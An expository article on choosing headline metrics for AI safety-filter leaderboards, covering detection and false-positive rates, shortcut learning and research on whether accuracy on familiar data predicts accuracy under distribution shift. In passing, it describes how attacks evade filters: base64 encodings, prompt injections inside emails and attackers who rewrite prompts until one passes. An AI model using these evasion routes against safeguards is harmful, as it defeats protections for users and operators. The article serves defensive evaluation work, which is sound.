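# Choosing headline metrics for AI safeguards under distribution shift

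## What a safety leaderboard scores and how its data can change

A safeguard is any component or form of training meant to stop an AI system from doing harm. Most safeguards on public leaderboards are filters, which are classifiers that label a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, as harmful or harmless. Developers also call them guardrails or guard models. A leaderboard runs many filters on the same test data and ranks them by one number, the headline metric.

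A safety filter's leaderboard score depends on the test data as much as on the filter, and the data change once the filter is in use. New kinds of attack appear, and the mix of users and languages changes. Statisticians call this distribution shift. A filter can score almost perfectly before a shift and miss most attacks after it, so the choice of headline metric affects which filters look safe. To account for shift, a leaderboard could rank filters by how well they detect attack types absent from the training data (a held-out-family score), by their lowest score across a set of subgroups (a worst-group score), or by their drop in score from familiar to new data (a gap score).

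### From labelled inputs to a headline metric

Scoring starts with inputs whose correct labels are settled. For *BELLS-O*, an independent leaderboard of 33 systems, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) assembled 1,400 requests to test input filters: 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm, such as cyber offences and self-harm, plus 300 harmless ones. They wrote some, took some from published datasets and generated the rest with a language model. Two of the authors approved every request, and they left out borderline cases.

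When a test set keeps borderline cases, a filter's score depends a good deal on how they are labelled. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 filters on data that came mostly from a collection of texts with toxicity scores. It counted a text as harmful if its score passed 0.5, then tried other cut-offs. The leading filter, Qwen Guard, caught 71.2% of the harmful texts with the cut-off at 0.3 and 92.3% with it at 0.7, though the filter itself was the same. Some labels are also wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 errors on an English benchmark and judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless texts with a bad label, compared with 3% of the apparent false alarms that were mislabelled. Its developers had an interest in that result, but a much smaller share of bad labels would be enough to change the ranking of filters that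 all score in the high nineties.

Most filters give each input a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe this step for the probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that runs on the internal activations of a larger model. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and an input counts as an attack when the number exceeds a threshold τ. The team set τ on separate validation data, by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which false alarms on ordinary traffic weighed most. Once τ is fixed, two rates describe the filter:

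- detection rate = harmful inputs flagged ÷ all harmful inputs
- false-positive rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs

Many papers call the detection rate "recall" or "true-positive rate". A filter's operating point is the threshold at which it runs. Raising the threshold can lower the detection rate and the false-positive rate but never increase them. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured one probe at two thresholds. At 0.5 it caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. At 0.9 it caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts.

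A detection rate therefore means very little without its false-positive rate. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest average detection rate on the jailbreak tests of Waibl and colleagues, at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 100% on detection. Harsh and colleagues ranked their 14 filters by detection alone, and first place depended on how they counted Qwen Guard's middle label, "controversial". Qwen Guard catches 83.97% of harmful texts and comes first if that label counts as harmful, but catches only 46.75% and comes tenth if it counts as safe. Their error counts imply that the first-placed version flagged about 46% of the harmless texts.

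The acceptable false-positive rate depends on the traffic. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter with 90% detection and a 1% false-positive rate flags 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless requests, so about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model processes, and compares detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the paper's own detector caught 65.3% of attacks, while PromptGuard, an earlier detector, caught 9.4%. The paper's detector was trained on the training portion of the same benchmark, which may explain part of its lead.

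Researchers who would rather not pick a threshold often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold rises from the lowest score, where the filter flags everything, to the highest, where it flags nothing. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. *Deepfake*, a review of ways to detect forged media, explains that a perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1 and random scores give 0.5.

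AUC measures how well a filter ranks inputs, but a service needs a decision on each input. Much of the area comes from false-positive rates that no service would accept, and two filters with the same AUC can have very different detection rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Many commercial filters also return a verdict without a score, so evaluators have no threshold to vary. For that reason, *Poly-Guard* (2025), a comparison of 19 filters, reports only F1 and rates at each filter's fixed operating point.

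F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. It is convenient as a single number, but it changes with the proportion of harmful inputs in the test data. The filter in the million-request example has an F1 of 0.15 on that traffic. With the same detection and false-positive rates, it has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that is half attacks.

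The last step is to average scores across datasets. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* calculates its "headline number" as the mean F1 over three datasets with equal weight, so the 450 prompts in one dataset count as much as the 5,083 in another. About 44% of the smaller set is unsafe and roughly 7% of the larger one is toxic, which makes their F1 scores hard to compare even before they are averaged. The leaderboard of GuardBench, a collection of safety datasets, averages F1 over six test sets, four of which consist of prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Granite Guardian 3.1 leads version 3.0 on that average by 86.38 to 85.51, but version 3.0 is ahead on English prompts alone.

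Some leaderboards combine more measures into one score. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, merged detection of plain harmful requests, detection of jailbreaks and the false-positive rate. LLM Guard caught 79.9% of one kind of harmful prompt and only 0.2% of the other, yet its composite score was 0.700, against 0.926 for the leader. BELLS-O, the successor to that benchmark, reports its measures separately, on the grounds that the right trade-off depends on where a filter will run. Scoring whole chat systems involves similar choices. The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades these systems relative to a reference system.

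### Familiar data, new data and shortcuts

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same sources as a filter's training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from sources or conditions absent from the training data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) train a model on samples from one distribution, then test it on held-out samples from that distribution and on samples from a second one. A good result on the first test supports claims only about new data from the same distribution.

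Whether data are familiar depends on the filter as well as the test set, and the people who build the test can misjudge this. In a content test by Waibl and colleagues, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other filters. An uncensored Mistral model had generated part of the test data. After a different model paraphrased those 380 requests, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores changed little. Waibl and colleagues attribute the lead to statistical traces of the generator in its text.

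A family is a set of test inputs that share a source or a type of attack, such as messages from one email archive or requests spelled out in ASCII art. A group is a subset of the test data that is defined in advance and has its own score on the leaderboard. Languages and categories of harm are natural groups, and a family can also be a group.

When a filter does well on familiar data and badly elsewhere, the usually suspected cause is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, including real-world ones. Fomin gives an example from filters. Among the 18 datasets in Fomin's study, the Enron dataset, an archive of company emails, is treated as entirely harmless, and six others contain only attacks. A filter trained on such a collection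 can learn the rule "formatted like an email, so harmless". The rule is always right on further Enron emails but fails on an email containing a prompt injection, which is the message an email assistant most needs a filter to stop.

Shortcuts can also make detectors flag harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues wrapped such requests in the phrasing of jailbreaks. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for the median general-purpose language model asked to judge harm. They think the specialised detectors respond to the form of an attack rather than its intent. Mariaccia and colleagues had found a corresponding failure to detect harmful requests. Filters that recognised elaborate jailbreaks missed harmful requests in simple encodings such as base64.

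### Three ways the data can change

The data can come from new sources. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, treats data as a mixture of domains. If P_d is the distribution of inputs in domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the data, the overall distribution is the sum of q_d × P_d. In its domain generalization setting, none of the test domains appears in the training data. One task is to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training slides. For a filter, the new domain might be a jailbreak technique nobody had used before, or prompts by a different set of writers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a case of the second kind. The filter that did best on 1,300 published prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B, got 91.0% of them right, but only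 33.8% of 145 prompts newly written for the study. With so few new prompts, the second figure could be off by about eight points either way, which is small compared with the 57-point drop.

The data can also change only in the shares q_d of each domain, with every test domain still appearing in training. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift. Suppose a filter catches 95% of direct harmful requests and 40% of role-play jailbreaks. If direct requests fall from 90% to 50% of attacks and the rest are role-play, the filter's overall catch rate falls from 89.5% to 67.5%, although its rate on each kind is unchanged. Real shifts often combine new domains with changed shares. For example, one WILDS task uses satellite images from later years than the training images (new domains) and from the same world regions (known domains). *BREEDS* (2020), another benchmark, uses "subpopulation shift"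 for subpopulations that a model has never seen, which would be new domains in WILDS's terms.

The third change is an attacker who adapts to the safeguard. The attacker submits a prompt, sees whether the filter blocks it, and keeps rewriting it until a version passes. The resulting inputs are ones this particular filter misses, so the data depends on which filter is in place, unlike when only the sources or the mix change. A 99% detection rate on a fixed test set gives little assurance against such an attacker, who needs only one prompt from the remaining 1% and can search for it.

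Kramár and colleagues observed this difference. They built test sets that differed from the training data, including some with much longer prompts, and found probe designs that performed better on long prompts. But the same techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Fomin gives a similar warning about leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out. A filter that passes this test may still fail against an attack designed to evade it.

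This section covers changes in the data that come from new sources or new mixes of known groups. Held-out-family, worst-group and gap scores on fixed test sets can all reflect these changes, but a good result on any of them does not show that a filter resists an attacker who adapts.

### Three invented filters

The filters and scores in this table are invented. Each filter has a 1% false-positive rate on all the data, so their detection rates can be compared directly. With real filters, the false-positive rate also changes with the data. The four families are types of attack absent from all three filters' training data.

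| Filter | Familiar data | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 25% |
| B | 90% | 76% | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 58% | 56% | 54% |

On familiar data A leads. Other headline metrics will put the three in a different order.

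## Evidence that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

If filters that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, a leaderboard could rank them on familiar data alone, and its operators wouldn't need to collect new attacks. Researchers have tested this relationship on thousands of models, most of them image classifiers. In many cases, the score on familiar data predicts the score on new data to within a point or two.

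### Rebuilt test sets

Researchers have compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, for well over a decade. Because these comparisons reuse the same test images, high scores might reflect tuning to those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set for each collection (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew images from the same sources, followed the original instructions for annotators, and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

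Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 data and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet data, but the order of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and AlexNet, an early neural network, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet. The original ImageNet leader dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, but this change in rank means little because the new leader also scored 72.2%.

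Recht and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on new ImageNet images. If developers had tuned their models to the old test images, the later, higher-scoring models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount, but Recht and colleagues think the new images are simply a little harder.

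They also showed that a small change in how images are selected can make a test set harder. From one pool of candidate photographs they built three ImageNet test sets, which differed in how often annotators had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third. On all three, the new scores were close to a linear function of the old ones. The absolute score on a new test set therefore depends a good deal on how its builders chose the items, and the same will be true of a safety leaderboard that collects new prompts.

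### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues asked how far this pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train many models on data from one distribution, varying the architecture, the training algorithm, the amount of data and the random seed.
2. Test each model on familiar and on new data.
3. Plot each model as a point, with its ID accuracy on one axis and its OOD accuracy on the other.

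They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations. On many pairs of datasets the points fell close to a line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every point lies exactly on the line.

| Familiar data | New data | R² | Models |
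|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from another collection | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Satellite images from later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | The same objects in other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
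| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | Photographs from cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |

The FMoW result is directly relevant to headline metrics because it shows that even a worst-group score can follow ID accuracy closely. FMoW's OOD score is each model's accuracy in the world region where it does worst. The iWildCam figure covers only models pretrained on ImageNet. For models trained from scratch on iWildCam, R² was 0.536. On a few datasets, such as the Camelyon17 tissue slides, ID and OOD accuracy showed no linear relationship.

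The axes of these plots are not ordinary percentages. A straight line in percentages must eventually leave the range from 0 to 100. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10, for example, was new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%, which would give a model with 40% on the original test an accuracy of −5% on the new one. (None of their CIFAR-10 models scored below 83%, so the problem did not arise in practice.) Miller and colleagues therefore apply the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, to both accuracies. It converts a proportion p into the value z for which a standard normal variable falls below z with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near its ends, so a step from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as a step from 50% to 60%. The lines fit much better on this scale, and their equation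 is:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the slope and intercept of the line relating probit-scaled accuracies for several pairs of datasets. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the slope is 0.842 and the intercept is −0.216. A model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a probit value of 1.645, so the line gives 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.169, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 87.9% on CIFAR-10.1. For a model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the prediction is 80.6%. The stronger model's lead grows from 5 points to about 7, even though the slope on the probit scale is below 1. The line's prediction is also close to a measured result. One network in the study by Recht and colleagues scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10, for which the line predicts 85.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and it actually scored 85.2%.

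Most changes a developer can make move a model along the same line. Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting) and the optimiser. They also tested networks after every pass through the training data and trained networks on random samples of between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. In each experiment the models stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. A network trained on 1% of the data is much less accurate on both tests, by amounts that fit the line.

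Training on data from another source can change the line that relates a model's ID and OOD accuracy. Fine-tuning is further training of a model already trained on other data, called its pretraining data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW scored higher on both tests but stayed on the usual line. On iWildCam, similar networks fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs show objects from many angles, which would help with cameras in new places but do little for FMoW's satellite images, all taken from above. When they tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without any CIFAR-10 training, the networks also left the line, and their ID and OOD scores were closer together. This matters for safeguards because many filters are fine-tuned language models, and their developers start from different base models and add different private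 data.

### Why models line up

Older theory bounds the difference between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on new data by a measure of the distance between the two distributions. It does not predict that the two accuracies fall along a line across models, and the bound can hold even if the models' ranking reverses on new data.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that implies a linear relationship between a classifier's probit values on two test sets. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy on the whole set is then Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)), so its probit value, (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), is linear in s. The same is true on a second test set with a different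 μ and σ, so the two probit values are linear in each other. The slope is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and the intercept is (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). The line is lower if the second set's images are harder on average, and flatter if their difficulty varies more.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives an earlier explanation, which assumes only that the test mixes easy and hard images. Suppose every classifier makes three times as many errors on hard images as on easy ones. If hard images go from 20% of the test to 50%, every classifier's error rate rises by the same factor, about 1.43, so scores fall but the classifiers' ranking stays the same.

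Both explanations assume that all classifiers find the same inputs hard. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) measure this as the probability that the weaker of two models is right on an input that the stronger one gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs, so the stronger models mostly got right what the weaker ones did, plus some more.

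Three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can illustrate how this produces a line, if each gets right every input that the weaker ones do. The 70% model also gets right a group of inputs that makes up 10% of the data, and the 80% model adds another group of the same size. On new data, these groups make up different shares. If both shares grow or shrink by the same factor, the three points stay on a straight line. If the factors differ moderately, the points stay near a line, and Mania and Sra prove a bound on how far a model can be from it.

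Mania and Sra also show that neither condition is enough alone. When the shift is large, the first slice might grow to 40% of the data while the second vanishes, and the accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%. The other failure, in which the models don't share their errors, matters more for a ranking. For a shift about as large as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 and three models with independent errors, accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% became 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model fell to last place, 16.3 points below the line. If the models had shared their errors in the ordered way, it could have missed the line by at most 5.5 points. The operator of a safety leaderboard already has the data to check for this, by counting the prompts on which a lower-ranked filter is right and a higher-ranked one is wrong. Why image classifiers share so many errors is still unexplained, and Mania and Sra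 leave open whether the cause is the training data or the kind of model.

Their analysis also suggests caution in interpreting the probit transform, because simpler fits are nearly as good. For ImageNet, a straight line through the raw percentages gives an R² of 0.988, two joined straight segments give 0.997, and the probit line gives 0.998. The ranking depends only on the relationship rising throughout, as it does in all three fits.

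Miller and colleagues also prove a result for an idealised case in which two classes form round Gaussian clouds in a high-dimensional space, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves them in a random direction. Linear classifiers' probit accuracies after the shift are then close to a linear function of those before it, and the deviations shrink as the number of dimensions grows. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the relationship can be far from linear. Shifts caused by new writers or a new year's traffic might plausibly be independent of the classifiers, but an attacker who rewrites prompts until one gets through chooses the shift based on the classifier's responses.

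### Looking for a line without labels

Plotting a model on these axes requires labelled data from the new distribution, which is expensive. For neural networks, Baek and colleagues avoided the need for labels by measuring agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer. Across more than 20 benchmarks, the agreement between pairs of networks lay on a line when, and only when, the networks' accuracies did, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

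An evaluator runs a pool of networks on familiar inputs and on unlabelled new ones, then measures how often each pair agrees on each set. After a probit transform, the evaluator fits a line relating agreement on the two sets. Only if the line fits well does the evaluator apply its slope and intercept to each network's in-distribution (ID) accuracy to predict its accuracy on the new inputs. For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, while the accuracy line has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. For a network with 80% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives 70.7% accuracy on the new inputs and the accuracy line gives 68.7%. Where agreement formed a line, the average error of such predictions was at most about two percentage points.

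Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested this approach alongside nine other ways to predict OOD performance from unlabelled data. They used 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets, and measured how well each method ranked the models by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order and −1 a reversed one. The agreement method scored 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, 0.859 on FMoW and 0.818 on CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic online comments. CivilComments is the dataset closest to the work of a safety filter. The method met Yu and colleagues' standard for success, 0.7, on 20 of the 29 datasets. It did badly on the three datasets they chose for having strong shortcuts, and it partly reversed the order on one of those, a set of chest X-rays.

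A leaderboard could try the same method on filters, but it would need new inputs that contain many attacks. If only one message in a thousand is an attack, two filters will agree on nearly everything because they both let harmless messages through, and their agreement will be almost no evidence of which attacks they catch.

### Training methods designed for new domains

If accuracy on new data mostly follows accuracy on familiar data, methods designed to improve only accuracy on new data should have trouble beating ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this with DomainBed, a common set of experiments on seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Each experiment trains a model on all but one domain and tests it on the one left out. The baseline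 was ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training data.

In the 2021 version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 methods and trained 58,000 models. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, and no improvement was statistically significant. On four of the datasets, ordinary training averaged 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the best published result on each dataset. They attribute ordinary training's result partly to using a larger network than some earlier papers, and suggest that better performance on familiar data is a main cause of better performance on new data.

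DomainBed also showed how much depends on the choice of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. Nobody can tune these on a truly unseen domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing them. Training-domain validation holds out part of each training domain and picks the settings that score best on the held-out data, which makes it a purely ID criterion. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains repeatedly, leaving out a different training domain each time, and picks the settings with the best average score on the omitted domains. Oracle selection picks the settings that score best on data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it only for comparison and do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

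In the results from 2020, ordinary training averaged 67.0% under training-domain validation, 63.8% under leave-one-domain-out and 68.9% under the oracle. Training-domain validation, the ID criterion, thus beat leave-one-domain-out, which imitates a new domain. Most of its 3.2-point lead comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which a digit's colour is a shortcut that changes between domains. Without that dataset, the lead is 0.8 points. The selection rule can also change how methods rank. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, came eighth of nine under training-domain validation and second under the oracle, again because of Colored MNIST. A held-out score therefore means something different if the developer could see results on the held-out data while choosing settings.

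### Language models

Evidence from language models is more recent and more mixed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked at loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text, and compared models' loss on general text with their loss on the right answers to test questions. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved at points during training) the two were related by a smooth curve:

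test loss ≈ K × (loss on general text − E₁)^κ + E₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of data, and K and κ are constants fitted to the checkpoints. Changing the model's size, optimiser or architecture barely moved the curve, but using a different set of pretraining data moved it a lot. Even removing duplicates from one dataset shifted it slightly.

Models trained on the same data can therefore fall on the same curve, but competing filters rarely have the same training data. Suppose one developer's filters follow the CIFAR-10.1 line from the worked example, and a rival's follow a line with the same slope and an intercept 0.2 higher. The rival's filter with 93.5% accuracy on familiar data would score 89.6% on new data, while the first developer's filter with 95% would score 87.9%. Each developer could safely pick its own best filter by accuracy on familiar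 data, but a leaderboard that ranked both developers' filters this way would put these two in the wrong order. Different pretraining data does not always put models on different lines. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that language models pretrained on different collections of text, then fine-tuned to answer questions, fell on a single line, perhaps because the collections were similar.

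Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined whether a model's scores on different OOD datasets are still correlated after accounting for ID accuracy. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples of a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. At intervals during training, they tested each model on the familiar dataset and on seven others. They then predicted each OOD score from the ID score and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. If some checkpoints were generally robust, they would do better than predicted on several new datasets at once, but the researchers found no consistent pattern. For the same two datasets, these differences could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another.

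Their scores also show how much the ranking of models from different families can depend on the choice of new data. After training on one dataset, the largest OLMo2 model scored 98.0% on familiar data and the largest OPT model 96.1%. OLMo2 did better on five of the seven new datasets, but on SciTail, a set of science questions, it scored 60.7% to OPT's 76.8%. These models were trained on very few examples of a single task, so the effect may be larger or smaller in filters trained on large collections of attacks.

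### What a line does to a ranking

When models lie on a rising line, a higher ID score always goes with a higher OOD score. Adding an OOD column to a leaderboard then changes the scores but hardly changes the ranking. Miller and colleagues likewise conclude that picking the best model for the new data reduces to picking the best one on the familiar data. ID accuracy would therefore be enough for ranking models, but the level of OOD accuracy can still matter to a buyer, who may be content with a filter that is right 98% of the time and unwilling to rely on one that is right 93% of the time.

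The exception is models with nearly equal ID accuracy, whose ranking can change on new data. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, ordinarily trained models stay within one point of the line. If they are right, two models can swap places only if the line puts them less than two points apart on the new data. Near the top of the CIFAR-10.1 line, a two-point gap corresponds to about one point of ID accuracy, since models with 97% and 98% ID accuracy are predicted to score 91.4% and 93.5% on the new data. Filters that all score in the high nineties may well be closer together than that. An OOD column could separate them, but only with a large test set, because even with 10,000 test items, sampling error can move a score by up to a point in either direction.

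Nearly all of these studies measured accuracy or loss, whereas a safety leaderboard would more likely compare detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. The same reasoning about rankings applies to either measure, as the invented filters show. On Families 1, 2 and 3, filter A catches the most attacks, followed by B and then C, just as on familiar data. A leaderboard that tested only those families would show lower numbers but the same ranking. On Family 4, A catches 25% of attacks, B 62% and C 54%, so no rising line relates these rates to those on familiar data.

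## Where the prediction fails or reverses

On some datasets, accuracy on familiar data barely predicts accuracy on new data. The best-known case is Camelyon17, the WILDS task of finding tumours in small patches of tissue from a new hospital, which stains and scans its slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar data scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new hospital. On a few datasets, the models that do best on familiar data do worst on new data.

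Random differences between training runs don't explain this spread, because it stayed large after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Training on heavily altered copies of the images, known as strong data augmentation, narrowed the spread without removing it. Another possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a large test set may hold few independent examples. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, the researchers replaced varied images with many altered copies of a few. Having fewer distinct test images increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than having fewer distinct training images did. A safety leaderboard could have the same problem if its 1,000 new attacks were all variations on 20 templates.

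The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can also break down when no obvious shortcut is involved. When Miller and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 test images, R² fell to 0.44. It was 0.93 when they used noise with the same covariance as the images.

### Five patterns

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists five patterns that can appear when researchers plot many models' OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy. An earlier survey by Wenzel and colleagues had found all of them except the falling line, where OOD accuracy drops as ID accuracy rises. The table's last column adds what each pattern means for a leaderboard that ranks by ID accuracy.

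| Pattern | Likely cause | Example | Ranking by ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | A mild shift | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | Roughly right |
| Vertical line | Several features fit the training data equally well, but only some work on new data | Sketches to photographs (PACS) | Near-ties that hide large differences |
| Horizontal line | A shift so severe that nothing the models learned carries over | Infographics to quick drawings (DomainNet) | An order among models that all fail |
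| No clear trend | As for the vertical line, but on a harder task, so ID accuracy varies too | Wildlife cameras in two places (Terra Incognita) | Arbitrary |
| Falling line | Features that help on familiar data mislead on new data | Camelyon17 | Reversed |

An invented filter with two clues shows how a falling line arises. Suppose the wording of a request points to the right label 85% of the time, on familiar and new data alike. The format of the request is a shortcut, which points to the right label 95% of the time on familiar data but only 20% of the time on new data. A filter that goes by format on a random share w of inputs, and by wording on the rest, has these accuracies:

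- ID accuracy = 85% + 10w points
- OOD accuracy = 85% − 65w points

A filter that ignores format scores 85% on both familiar and new data. One that uses format half the time scores 90% on familiar data and 52.5% on new data, and one that uses only format scores 95% and 20%. Every gain on familiar data comes from using this shortcut more, which lowers accuracy on new data. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where giving a model one more shortcut feature lowers its error on familiar data and raises it on new data, provided the feature's behaviour changes enough between the two.

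### A falling line on Camelyon17

To look for this pattern in real data, Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the creators of WILDS had already trained from different random seeds. They froze all but the final layer of each network and retrained that layer from ten new seeds, for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 ordinary models.

They also wanted models that solve the task in different ways, so they repeated the procedure with a diversity penalty. In each run, they trained 24 copies of the final layer together and minimised

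classification loss + 10 × diversity loss

The diversity loss compares the copies' gradients, which measure how strongly each copy's output responds to each feature. The loss is high when two copies respond to the same features, so minimizing it pushes them towards different ones. Training with this loss produced another 24,000 models.

Among the ordinary models, changing the seed of the final layer made little difference. When the number of epochs varied, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose for nearly all of the ten networks, though over a narrow range of ID accuracy. The diverse models covered a much wider range and showed more clearly that OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the best models for the new hospital were not the best ones on ID data.

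Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they sampled too narrow a set of models. To show this, they plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks on one chart. The chart showed a vertical line instead of the falling lines. Differences between the networks hid the trend within each one, and fixing the number of epochs removed most of the variation that produced it.

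Choosing models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. A researcher who keeps only the version of each model with the best ID accuracy throws away any version with slightly lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. The remaining versions form a thin vertical slice of the plot, in which a trade-off cannot show up. This is a problem for training-domain validation, the selection rule that did best in DomainBed. A leaderboard that ranks on familiar data has the same problem, because developers will submit whichever version scores highest on that data.

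The criticism does not account for all the positive results. On CIFAR-10 and the FMoW satellite images, the networks that Miller and colleagues tested after every epoch covered a wide range of ID accuracy and still fell on one rising line. The number of epochs therefore matters on some datasets and not on others. However, Miller and colleagues did not use a diversity penalty, and Teney and colleagues point out that networks with different architectures often learn much the same thing.

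The evidence from Camelyon17 is also limited, because the clearest inverse correlations come from final layers trained with an unusual penalty. The researchers chose the penalty's strength to produce a wide range of ID accuracies, and few developers would build a product this way. But Teney and colleagues also tried more common training methods on five other datasets, recording accuracy after every epoch, and found inverse correlations on four of them. One of the four consists of abstracts of scientific papers, which models assign to one of 172 categories, with new data from a different period. The trade-off there appeared both within and between training methods. The exception was a dataset of hospital records, where the relationship was mostly positive.

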